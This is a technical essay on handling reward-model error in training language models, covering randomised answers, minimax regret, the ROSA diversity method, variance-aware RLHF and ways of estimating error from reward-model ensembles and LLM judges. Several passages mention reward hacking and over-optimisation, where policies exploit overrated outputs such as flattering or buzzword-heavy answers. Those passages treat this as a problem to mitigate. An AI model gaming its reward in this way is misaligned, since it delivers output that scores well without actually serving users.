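Some methods build an aversion to low policy values into the objective. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) studies systems that infer what people want from demonstrations, which are usually consistent with many reward functions. Its method, BROIL, balances the average policy value against the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of possible policy values. BROIL performed better overall than one method that considered only the worst case and another that ignored risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists robotics, finance and healthcare as areas where designers would want a policy that is robust to uncertainty about the reward.

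Markowitz allocation does better than B on this measure. The average over the worst 5% of possible policy values is 0.07 for the Markowitz allocation, −0.19 for B and −1.61 for A. If we apply the same measure to the reward that one user receives, B stays at −0.19 and the Markowitz allocation falls to −0.54. A designer who wants to limit bad outcomes therefore has to decide whether to apply the measure to the policy's value or to the reward from a single answer.

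*"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) studies when a random decision can beat every fixed one. When the decision maker knows the probabilities, a fixed decision is optimal if the risk measure is mixture-quasiconcave, meaning that a random mixture of options is never less risky than its least risky option. Variance and conditional value at risk have this property, but some other risk measures do not.

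*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) contains a small example of how a coin toss can help. One option costs 5 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The other costs 1.4 with probability 50% and otherwise nothing. The risk measure is the larger of two numbers:

- 80% of the average cost plus 20% of the average over the worst tenth of outcomes
- the average cost over the worst half of outcomes

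Both options have a risk of 1.4, the first because of its rare large loss and the second because of its frequent small one. Tossing a coin between them gives 1.12 on the first number and 1.2 on the second, so the risk falls to 1.2. But this lower risk applies only before the toss. Once the coin has landed, the risk is 1.4 either way, so the improvement is a weak reason to randomise a chatbot's answer.

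### Worst-case choice

Randomising has a stronger justification when the designer can't assign probabilities to the errors. In a talk also called *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty*, Wiesemann describes a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone who always calls red might have no chance of winning, whereas tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance whatever the urn contains.

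The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If exactly one of two candidates is correct and the designer has no idea which, tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance of a correct answer, while always choosing the same candidate could mean always being wrong. A designer who trusts an estimate that the first candidate is 60% likely to be correct should return it, but one who distrusts that estimate may prefer the coin toss's guarantee. Delage and colleagues show that, for any risk measure that is averse to unknown probabilities and satisfies a mild continuity condition, there are problems in which a random decision beats every fixed one.

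Focusing on the worst case doesn't always lead to mixing. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers a planner who knows only that the average benefit of treatment A lies between L_A and U_A, and that of treatment B between L_B and U_B. To maximise the worst possible outcome, the planner should give everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound. Both treatments could be at their lower bounds at once, so the worst case for a mix is just an average of the two bounds. The urn is different because few red balls must mean many blue ones, so the two colours can't both be scarce.

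Spreading probability across outputs improves the worst case only if the outputs can't all be at their worst together. Taylor's assumption meets this condition because it limits the average hidden cost under the reference policy, so a large hidden cost on one output leaves less for the others. A quantilizer can therefore have a guarantee even when the user receives only one output.

When uncertainty is extreme, worst-case reasoning leads to an even split, regardless of the options' scores. The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that equal weights come close to maximising the lowest expected value when all options are highly and similarly uncertain.

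### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the best result the planner could have achieved and the result they actually get. The minimax-regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Let z be the fraction of people who receive treatment B. If B is the better treatment, the largest possible regret is (1 − z)(U_B − L_A), because the other people missed out on B. If A is better, it is z(U_A − L_B). Raising z reduces the first and increases the second, so the best z makes them equal:

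z = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

This lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever either treatment could be better. The rule therefore always diversifies in such cases, whereas maximising the worst outcome doesn't.

The formula is easier to compare with Markowitz allocation if we write each range as an estimate plus or minus some amount. Let Δ be B's estimate minus A's, and let H be the sum of the two amounts. Then

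z = 1/2 + Δ/(2H).

Markowitz allocation divides probability between two equally noisy candidates in the same way, with gσ² in place of H. But the minimax-regret rule doesn't take into account which option is less certain. Suppose one answer has a known reward of 1 and another has an estimated reward of 0.8. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.4, the minimax-regret rule returns the uncertain answer 25% of the time. If it could be wrong by up to 2, the probability rises to 45%. Markowitz allocation would give the uncertain answer no probability, since it has both a lower estimate and a higher variance. Manski's argument therefore supports mixing, but not weighting outputs by their reliability.

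Mixing helps most when the options are closely matched. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) compares the best fraction with the best all-or-nothing choice when the two possible losses, U_B − L_A and U_A − L_B, add up to 1. If one loss is z and the other is 1 − z, the largest regret is z(1 − z) for the fraction and the smaller of z and 1 − z for the all-or-nothing choice. Mixing therefore reduces the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.25 when z = 0.5, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 when z = 0.9.

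Splitting a population between two treatments gives a more dependable result than tossing a coin, which is the only option when one user receives one output. Suppose one treatment is better than the other by 1, and the planner doesn't know which. With an even split, the average regret per person is always 0.5. Tossing one coin for everyone gives a regret of 0 or 1, which also averages 0.5. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that when the data are uninformative, both rules minimise the largest average regret. If the planner squares the regret before averaging, the split gives 0.25 and the coin toss 0.5, so only the split is optimal.

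### Learning from varied outputs

Manski also argues for diversifying because it provides evidence. Suppose students in a school district complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years, and the district is considering a new preparatory programme. Nothing is known about the programme, so the average for its students could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The minimax-regret rule assigns it (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of the students.

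After a year, 90% of those students have completed their first grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the programme's share to 40%. In Manski's example, the share then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the programme's average turns out to be 3.1. If a district had started with the midpoint of the initial range, 2.0, as its estimate and always chosen the option with the higher estimate, it would never have tried the programme.

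This is a good reason to vary a model's answers if someone records how well they work. A designer who cares only about average reward, and who looks far enough ahead, would also try uncertain options to learn from them, so the reason doesn't depend on minimax regret or risk aversion.

Varying the answers also means that people who ask the same question get different answers. Manski considers the objection that this treats equals unequally. Everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but people end up with different treatments. Societies already accept this in random tax audits and jury selection. Chatbot users are also accustomed to varying answers, although the variation would be harder to defend if the output decided whether someone received a benefit.

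### Delivering several outputs

A designer who can show the user several answers has a better reason to vary them. If the user can recognise the best answer, the set is worth as much as its best member. In the three-candidate example, B alone is worth 1.00 on average, B and C together are worth 1.24, and B and A together are worth 1.19. A is almost as useful as C as a second answer, despite its much lower posterior mean, because the user can ignore it if it is bad and benefit if it is unexpectedly good. Uncertainty can therefore make an optional answer more valuable, even though it counts against an answer that a risk-averse user has to accept.

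GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) train models with this kind of objective in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over several. The functions might represent users with different tastes, several correct answers to one question, or uncertainty about the reward model.

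The main version, ROSA+Max, draws n outputs Y₁, …, Yₙ independently from the policy, draws a reward function R, and maximises the average of

max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ)).

Each reward function counts only the output it rates highest. During training, an output gets credit for the amount by which it raises that highest rating, so a second copy of a successful answer gets no credit.

#### Why the best policy is random

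GX-Chen and colleagues prove their main result for m equally likely reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy produces the answer that reward function i accepts. The chance that n draws include it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the objective is

(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

With n ≥ 2 draws, each equal increase in an answer's probability adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The best policy therefore gives each of the m answers probability 1/m, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help. With two reward functions and two draws, a policy that gives each answer half the time succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one that always gives the same answer.

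The result holds only with both several draws and several reward functions. With n = 1, the objective is linear in the probabilities, so the argument against spreading applies again. With only one reward function, always returning its highest-scoring output is optimal for any n.

If reward function i has probability αᵢ, the optimal policy makes

αᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

equal for every answer it can return. Answers whose reward functions are too improbable get nothing, much as Markowitz allocation leaves out assets below the baseline. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and two draws, the policy returns the first answer two thirds of the time, the second one third of the time, and the third never. Drawing more outputs evens out the probabilities. For two reward functions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the optimal split is 70% to 30% with two draws and 53% to 47% with eight.

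The abstract's claim that the diversity is "obtained without sacrificing expected reward" holds when the reward functions are equally likely, but not in general. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, always giving the first answer satisfies a single user 70% of the time, while the policy that is optimal for two draws does so only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

Drawing answers at random is also a substitute for coordinating them. A system that planned both answers together would show one of each and succeed every time, compared with 75% for the two independent draws. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a method from concurrent work that writes several answers one after another in a single response, so that later answers can take account of earlier ones. They point out that this requires long responses in a strict format, while independent draws can run in parallel.

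Other ways of making a model's outputs more varied can reward bad answers. A bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out a policy is, gives every output some probability, even the poor ones. Multiplying the reward by a measure of diversity can make a policy that is right half the time score higher than one that nearly always gives the same right answer. ROSA+Max avoids both problems in the cases that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, but it needs a believable distribution over reward functions.

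#### Experiments with language models

The first test used a very small language model that produced only whole numbers. One reward function gave +1 when all the generated numbers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number of the prompt, and −1 when none did. The other reversed the signs. The two rewards averaged to zero for every output, so ordinary reinforcement learning learned nothing. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

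The researchers then trained Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They used four equally likely reward functions, each of which gave reward only for correct answers within one range of lengths: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Training ran for 10,000 steps, with 16 problems per step and eight answers to each. They then measured the models' pass@k on MATH500, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

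The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning mostly gave answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The ROSA model used all four length ranges and was equally accurate overall, but the variety was not always useful. For one short calculation with complex numbers, it produced both a 196-character answer and a 4,245-character answer that repeated the same steps, with general remarks about complex numbers in between.

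The last experiment is closer to the problem of reward error. Each MATH problem had eight judges, and each judge gave a reward of 1 to any response that matched the judge's assigned answer. Only six, three or one of the eight had the correct answer, and the model had no information about which. With these wrong judges included, ROSA performed better than ordinary reinforcement learning and two cautious methods, one that used the lowest of the eight rewards and another that subtracted their standard deviation from their average. Models trained using ROSA with noisy judges also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a separate mathematics competition.

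The cautious methods were weak baselines in this setting, so the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. If even one judge is wrong, no answer can satisfy all eight, so every answer's lowest reward is 0. With three correct judges, the right answer has an average reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which gives it a negative score, lower than an answer that every judge rejects.

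Pass@k also favours a policy that spreads probability over several answers. Suppose three of the eight judges have the correct answer and the other five each have a different wrong one. With eight draws, the policy that maximises the ROSA+Max objective gives the correct answer on 27% of draws, so at least one of the eight is correct 92% of the time. A user who receives only one answer would do much better with the answer that the most judges accept, which in this example is always correct.

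## Does weighting by reward variance make training safer?

A steadier average reward matters most when one decision affects many answers, as training a model does. Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores builds the errors in those scores into every later answer. To limit the damage, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's method lets unreliable scores change the policy less than reliable ones. This method comes closest to Markowitz allocation over outputs.

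Risk here means the chance that errors in the scores lead to a new policy that is truly no better than the reference policy. If a developer retrained the reward model many times on fresh data and trained a new policy each time, the risk would be the share of those policies that failed to improve on the reference policy, with a slight decline counting the same as a collapse.

### Why the error covariance gives the lowest risk

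Let s be the vector of scores, r the vector of true rewards, S the error covariance and d the change in the policy's probabilities. The entries of d sum to zero because any probability added to one output has to come from others. The developer looks for the d with the highest estimated gain, s′d, while keeping d′Md below some limit.

The matrix M defines how the method measures distance. If M is the identity matrix, the method treats all outputs alike. If M = S, the distance is the variance of the error in the estimated gain. As long as no probability would become negative, the best change has the same form as in the benchmark version of Markowitz allocation:

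d = kM⁻¹(s − c1),

where k is a positive number that sets the size of the step and c is the baseline that makes the changes sum to zero. Let u be the change that the method would make if the scores were exactly right, leaving out k. The true gain r′d then equals k times s′u. For normal errors with mean zero, s′u is normal with mean r′u and variance u′Su, so

risk = Φ(−r′u / √(u′Su)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

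The fraction is a Sharpe ratio, the true gain from u divided by the standard deviation of the error in the estimate of that gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is highest when u is proportional to S⁻¹(r − c1), with c now computed from the true rewards. Setting M = S produces this change. Banerjee and colleagues compare the covariance-weighted distance only with the ordinary distance, while *Risk-Aware Alignment* covers every distance of the form d′Md.

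Suppose a policy gives equal probability to three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The worst response's score has an error variance of 16, the other two have error variances of 1, and the errors are independent. With the ordinary distance, u is (−1, 0, 1), the true gain is 2, and the error variance is 16 + 1 = 17. The risk is Φ(−2/√17), or 31%. Measuring distance by the covariance reduces the risk to 21%. Both figures stay the same if the response with the noisier score is the best instead of the worst.

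With only two responses, the covariance makes no difference to the risk. The only possible change is to move probability from one response to the other, and it moves towards the one with the higher score whichever distance is used.

The formula for risk doesn't include the step size k. Halving a small step halves the average gain but leaves the risk unchanged, so a low-risk step can bring almost no improvement. For their comparison, Banerjee and colleagues shrink the variance-aware limit until it lies inside the ordinary one. This further limits how far the new method moves, but the theorem would hold without the shrinking.

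### How small a small step is

The formula holds only while every probability stays positive, so the step can't subtract more from any response than its current probability. This is easy to satisfy for three responses with a probability of 1/3 each. But a language model could write an enormous number of responses, most with tiny probabilities, and a step small enough for all of them would be useless. The theorem is more realistic for a short list of candidates. With 16 candidates that start with equal probability, each can lose up to 1/16.

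Banerjee and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on small steps. It comes from maximising

s′d − β√(d′Sd).

If β is large enough, the true gain from every possible change is at least this amount, with high probability. Making no change scores zero, so the chosen policy is then no worse than the reference policy. (The theorem as printed has confidence falling as β rises, but its proof implies the opposite.) Because the developer picks the change after seeing the scores, β also has to allow for the optimizer's curse. For a single change fixed in advance, 95% confidence requires β = 1.64. For 16 candidates, the proof's formula gives 6.9. The required β grows with the square root of the number of prompt-response pairs, so the rule would hardly ever permit a change if applied to a whole language model.

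### The missing baseline

For training, Banerjee and colleagues replace the quadratic distance with a version of the KL divergence in which each output's log density ratio is multiplied by its error variance. They maximise the average score subject to

Σ w(y)σ²(y) log(w(y)/p(y)) ≤ ε,

and arrive at the exponential formula without a baseline, in which w(y) is proportional to p(y)exp(s(y)/(βσ²(y))).

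The published proof divides each output's contribution to the objective by that output's own variance. This changes the problem, because the variances differ. The correct solution needs a multiplier ν to make the probabilities sum to one. At the best policy, a little extra probability must be worth the same amount for every output:

s(y) − βσ²(y)[log(w(y)/p(y)) + 1] = ν.

Rearranging gives

w(y) = p(y) exp((s(y) − ν)/(βσ²(y)) − 1).

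The −1 rescales every output equally, but ν is divided by the variance, so it affects some outputs more than others and has to stay in the formula. In an ordinary KL problem, all the variances are equal, and ν disappears when the probabilities are rescaled.

Even with the correct solution, a very strong penalty doesn't hold the policy at the reference. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference and have the same score, but their error variances are 4 and 1. The solution gives the noisy output 26% and the reliable one 74%, however large β is. This happens because the weighted penalty can be negative, since moving probability from the noisy output to the reliable one subtracts more from the penalty than it adds.

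*Risk-Aware Alignment* uses the centred score (s(y) − b)/σ²(y). If the density ratio is exp((s(y) − b)/(βσ²(y))), with b set so that the probabilities sum to one, the policy doesn't change when all candidates have the same score. The table applies the three formulas to the earlier pair of candidates, one with score 2 and error variance 4, the other with score 1 and error variance 1. The reference policy gives each candidate a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

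| Formula | Probability of noisy candidate | After adding 10 to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Published exponential formula | 38% | 0.03% |
| Correct solution of the published problem | 33% | 33% |
| Centred score | 61% | 61% |

The centred score moves probability towards the noisy candidate because that candidate scores higher, though less than it would if the score were reliable. The published formula moves probability away from the noisy candidate, and a meaningless change in the scores can make this shift much larger.

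The same flaw affects the risk. In the three-response example, small steps based on the published formula have a risk of 3% if the noisy response is the worst and 45% if it is the best. Adding 10 to every reward makes the risk almost zero in one case and almost 100% in the other. The centred score has a risk of 21% in all of these cases. The 2025 proof that the covariance lowers risk also omits the requirement that probabilities sum to one, so its formula gives a risk of 1.3% instead of 21% when the noisy response is the worst. The conclusion about which distance is better still holds once the baseline is restored.

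In practice, training may produce the centred weights instead of the ones the formula gives. Banerjee and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small. PPO programs commonly subtract the penalty from the score and treat the result as a fixed reward for each sampled response. Such a program stops changing the policy when s(y) − βσ²(y)log(w(y)/p(y)) is the same for every response, which is the condition for the centred weights.

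But these weights still differ from the theorem's best change, because any KL penalty depends on how likely each output was to begin with. Suppose the reference policy gives the noisy response a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. For small steps, an ordinary KL penalty gives a risk of 34%, and weighting it by variance lowers this only to 29%. The theorem's change still has a risk of 21%.

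### Simulated choices

Any rule that simply avoids noisy options would look deceptively good on the three-arm bandit described earlier, where the risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. *Risk-Aware Alignment* has a more convincing simulation, with bandits of 50 to 1,000 arms. The variance-aware method had a risk of 5–7%, compared with 16–19% for the method that ignored the variances. The advantage is much smaller than in the three-arm case, but it holds across a wide range of problem sizes.

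The benefit depends on how much the error variances differ. In another simulation, Banerjee and colleagues drew error variances between 3 and 100 and found that the ordinary method's results varied 16 times as much as the variance-aware method's. With variances between 3 and 10, the ratio was 1.5. If all the error variances were equal and the errors independent, the two methods would make the same change.

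### Training language models

Banerjee and colleagues then trained three small language models with both ordinary and variance-aware PPO. For each combination of language model and reward source, they trained 80 policies with each method. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two collections of chatbot questions.

For GPT-2, the scores came from an ensemble of ten reward models that shared most of their weights. The average of the ten scores was the reward, and their sample variance was the error variance. A larger reward model, based on Llama 3, supplied the true reward. To keep the two methods at a similar KL divergence, the researchers set the penalty coefficient to 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-aware version.

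For the other two language models, the judge was a large commercial or open model. It was instructed to imagine a diverse population and give a range, between 1 and 100, for how those people would rate a text's aesthetic value. The reward used in training was a random number from this range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward.

| Trained model | Source of scores | Mean true reward, ordinary / variance-aware | Variance across policies, ordinary / variance-aware | Risk, ordinary / variance-aware |
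|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.076 / 0.012 | 29% / 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 / 29.25 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 48% / 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 36% / 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 / 45.98 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 18% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 / 28.36 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 / 32.13 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 39% / 16% |
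| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 / 46.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 29% / 24% |

The variance-aware policies' scores were consistently less spread out and less likely to fall below the reference policy's, but they were no better on average. On the 100-point scale, the two methods' means never differed by more than 0.04, and none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

The published significance tests overstate the evidence that risk fell. They give p-values below 0.05 for all seven reductions, but a standard one-sided test with 80 policies per method gives about 0.19 for the fall from 48% to 41% and 0.24 for each of the two falls from 29% to 24%. The other four reductions are clearly significant.

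More importantly, all 80 GPT-2 policies in each group of the experiment learned from the same ensemble, and so from the same reward errors. They differed because training and evaluation involve random sampling. The results therefore show that variance-aware training is more repeatable on one set of scores, but they don't measure the risk in the theorem, which is how often such training would fail with a different reward model.

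Another weakness of the tests with a judge is that they include no lasting error for a policy to exploit, such as a preference for long answers. Their rewards vary randomly around the true reward, with exactly the variance the method assumes, and training draws a new error every time. The Qwen policies may also have changed very little, since the paper lists their learning rate as 3.14 × 10⁻⁹, thousands of times smaller than the rates for the other two models.

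As expected, variance-aware training made less difference when the judge used a narrower scale. With scores from 1 to 100, ordinary training of the Qwen model produced 4.5 times as much variance across policies as variance-aware training. With scores from 1 to 10, where the error variances differed much less, the ratio was 1.8. The narrower scale also changed the strength of the penalties relative to the rewards, so the error variances may not explain the whole fall in the ratio.

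*Risk-Aware Alignment* also tested its method, RAPO, on a larger scale. One test used 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts, a setting that fits the theorem better than the full range of possible texts. The researchers also ran PPO on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B with five trust-region sizes, which limit how far training can move the policy. Testing several sizes matters because the proof doesn't cover large steps.

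### Subtracting the variance from the reward

A simpler way to use the error variance is to lower the score when the variance is high. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), uncertainty-weighted optimisation scores each response by the average of the ensemble's reward estimates minus a constant times their variance. In tests in *Risk-Aware Alignment*, this penalty barely helped or made things worse.

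The three-response example suggests why. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance lowers the noisy response's score by 1.6 and the others' scores by 0.1. The risk falls from 31% to 20% if the noisy response is the worst, but rises to 45% if it is the best. The penalty shifts each score by a fixed amount but doesn't reduce its random error. Dividing by the variance reduces the effect of that error without assuming the response is bad.

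The penalty makes more sense when unreliable scores are also too high. Suppose the noisy response is the worst and its score is too high by 4 on average. The risk is then 69% with no adjustment, 37% with variance weighting, and 34% with a penalty of 0.25 times the variance, which is just enough to remove the bias.

Long training runs can create this situation by pushing a model towards unfamiliar outputs that the reward models overrate. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), a model trained on an ensemble's average score showed clear over-optimisation on a summarisation task. Adding the penalty eliminated the over-optimisation and raised the gold score. The paper suggests that the penalty discourages unfamiliar outputs whether they are good or bad. This trade-off is worthwhile if most of them are bad. The penalty did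 poorly in *Risk-Aware Alignment*, but the two results are compatible because the value of a penalty depends on whether disagreement among reward models is a sign of overrating.

The size of the penalty is hard to set for the same reason, and it depends on the scale of the scores, as risk aversion does in Markowitz allocation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes several studies that use the penalty and criticizes their ensembles for requiring extra memory and computation.

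### Shrinking the training signal

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for reliability inside group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO scores a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a response.

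They multiply each response's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + error variance),

which is Smith and Winkler's shrinkage factor. When the error variance is large, the factor is close to the signal variance divided by the error variance, so very noisy responses get roughly the treatment that variance weighting would give them. When the error variance is small, the factor approaches 1. Dividing by the variance alone would give a nearly certain score almost unlimited influence.

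Their example shows that the baseline matters here too. In it, a request for a brief tip gets four responses. A good one scores 8, and a long, repetitive one full of buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group average to 9. GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. The new factor can shrink the bad response's advantage almost to zero, but the formula still subtracts the ordinary average of 9, so training still discourages the good response. Leaving the unreliable score out of the average would lower the baseline to 5.3 and make the good response's advantage positive.

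In the three-response example, using the shrinkage factor with a signal variance of 1 and a plain average lowers the risk from 31% to 27%. Most of the further fall to 21% comes from using a baseline that weights scores by their reliability. Shrinking towards the correct prior mean of 1 would reduce the risk to 16%, if the developer knew that mean. The covariance theorem doesn't rule this out, since it only compares ways of measuring distance for fixed scores.

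Pan and colleagues estimate the error variance from the width of an interval that should contain the true reward 90% of the time. For a normal distribution, the formula should use half the width, but theirs uses the full width, which makes the estimate four times too large. They then subtract it from the total variance to estimate the signal variance. If the real error variance is at least a third of the real signal variance, the result is zero or negative, and the method nearly stops training.

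The abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test responses where each method was most confident, the new model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing methods. The paper leaves tests of the trained language models to future work.

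### Errors that recur across prompts

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the errors are independent, which makes the covariance matrix diagonal. Under that assumption, training on many prompts removes most of the risk even without weighting. If the three-response example recurs on ten unrelated prompts, the ordinary method's risk falls from 31% to 6%, and the weighted method's falls from 21% to 0.6%. With a hundred prompts, both risks are below one in a million.

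The remaining danger comes from errors that many prompts share. Suppose the noisy response is always written in the same elaborate style, and the reward model misjudges that style by the same amount every time. Adding prompts then doesn't help the ordinary method, whose risk stays at 31%. Weighting by variance reduces the risk to 4%, even though it wrongly treats the errors as independent, because it moves less probability to or from the elaborate responses. Using the full covariance matrix would work better, because it would show that those scores all share the same error. Training could then rely on comparisons between the other responses, bringing the risk close to zero as the number of prompts grows. To use the matrix, the developer would need to know which errors are correlated.

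## Can reward errors be measured well enough to diversify against them?

An investor can estimate how assets move together from years of past returns. A developer has no such record of reward errors, because measuring an error requires knowing the true reward. Developers usually estimate the errors from the reward models themselves, using how much several models' scores for an output differ, how wide a range of scores one model gives it, or how much a model predicts people's opinions of it will vary.

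### Disagreement between reward models

The most common method is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds or some other part of their training. Every model scores every candidate. A candidate's average score is its estimated reward, and the sample variance of its scores across models is the estimated error variance. The sample covariance of two candidates' scores across models is the estimated covariance of their errors.

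Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of ten identically trained models shows how much these estimates depend on what the developer measures. The prompts came from RewardBench, where each prompt has two answers, one known to be better. The table gives the variance across the ten models, first of the better answer's score and then of its margin over the other answer's score.

| Prompts | Score, mean variance | Lead, mean variance | Lead, median variance | Implied correlation between the two answers' errors |
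|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the two answers' errors each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the lead has variance 2v(1 − ρ), which gives the last column. With independent errors, the lead would have twice the variance of a single score. Its variance was lower than that on every kind of prompt, so treating the errors as independent would fit these reward models poorly. The theory in Banerjee and colleagues' *Risk-Aware Alignment* allows for correlated errors. On the harder chat prompts, the mean variance of the lead is more than three times the median, so a minority of prompts account for most of the disagreement.

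Much of the disagreement between reward models about single scores arises because each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that these constants make the lowest or median score in an ensemble meaningless. They therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A developer whose models are already trained can instead subtract each model's average score for the candidates before calculating variances.

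Even then, ten models give only a rough estimate. For normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for a variance runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate.

### Uncertainty from a single judge

Many developers use a general language model as a judge instead of training a reward model. The easiest sign of uncertainty to obtain is then the judge's margin, the gap between its two highest scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether small margins identify the prompts where the judge's choices most need improvement. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and stored reference scores stood in for the true reward.

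Suppose a developer can look up the reference scores for a quarter of the prompts and return the best answer to each of those. Checking the prompts with the smallest margins gave an average reward of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for checking prompts at random and 0.834 for the ideal choice of prompts. The margin was also a poor guide to where outcomes were uncertain, because the reference scores of the four answers tended to differ slightly more when the margin was large (a correlation of 0.16). The method needs them to differ more when the margin is small.

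One reason is that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so the top score was tied 99% of the time. A judge with finer scores might produce more informative margins. Landesberg also found that when margins were wide, mistakes were slightly less frequent but often larger, and these effects roughly cancelled.

Two other measures worked better than the margin on a subset of 500 prompts. One was the standard deviation of five scores for the same answer, and the other was the width of a 95% range given by the judge. Both had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain from checking a prompt, compared with 0.01 for the margin. Checking the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% for choosing prompts by margin.

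The ranges were too narrow, however, and contained the reference score only 74% of the time. If errors are normal and every range is too narrow by the same factor, the real error variances are about three times what the ranges imply. Tripling the risk aversion g in Markowitz allocation corrects for a constant factor like this, but not for ranges that are accurate for some answers and far too narrow for others. Repeated scoring can miss an error entirely, because if a judge gives a flattering answer the same inflated score five times, the standard deviation of those scores is zero.

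*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) tested a leading language model on judging dice whose true bias the researchers knew, and found that the model's stated confidence was no guide to its actual error. The paper instead proposes a small regression that uses existing human labels to learn how far to trust the judge on each item.

The same paper separates a judge's ignorance from disagreement among the people it stands in for. This distinction matters for distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards instead of a single number. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains such a model on ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The model predicts several quantiles for each quality (the values below which given shares of the ratings fall), and a second network combines them into one distribution.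 A language model that Dorka then trained with a utility function that heavily penalises low rewards produced fewer extremely poor responses.

Dorka describes the predicted spread as variation in people's preferences, which more data wouldn't remove, so it is the wrong input for Markowitz allocation. Suppose half of users would rate an answer 10 and the other half 0, and the reward model knows this exactly. The ratings have a variance of 25, but the estimated average of 5 has no error. A designer has reason to avoid this answer to spare individual users a bad one, but not to reduce uncertainty about the policy value.

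### Errors that reward models share

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. Suppose N reward models have errors of variance σ² on the same output, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. (The correlations in Markowitz's matrix are between outputs, whereas r is between reward models.) The average of the N scores has an error variance of

σ²(r + (1 − r)/N),

by the same formula as for a portfolio of equally correlated assets. The sample variance of the N scores averages only σ²(1 − r), because the shared part of the error cancels when the models are compared. A developer who assumed that the models were independent would divide this by N to estimate the error variance of the average. For r = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the results are:

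| Number of reward models | True error variance of the average | Estimate from disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
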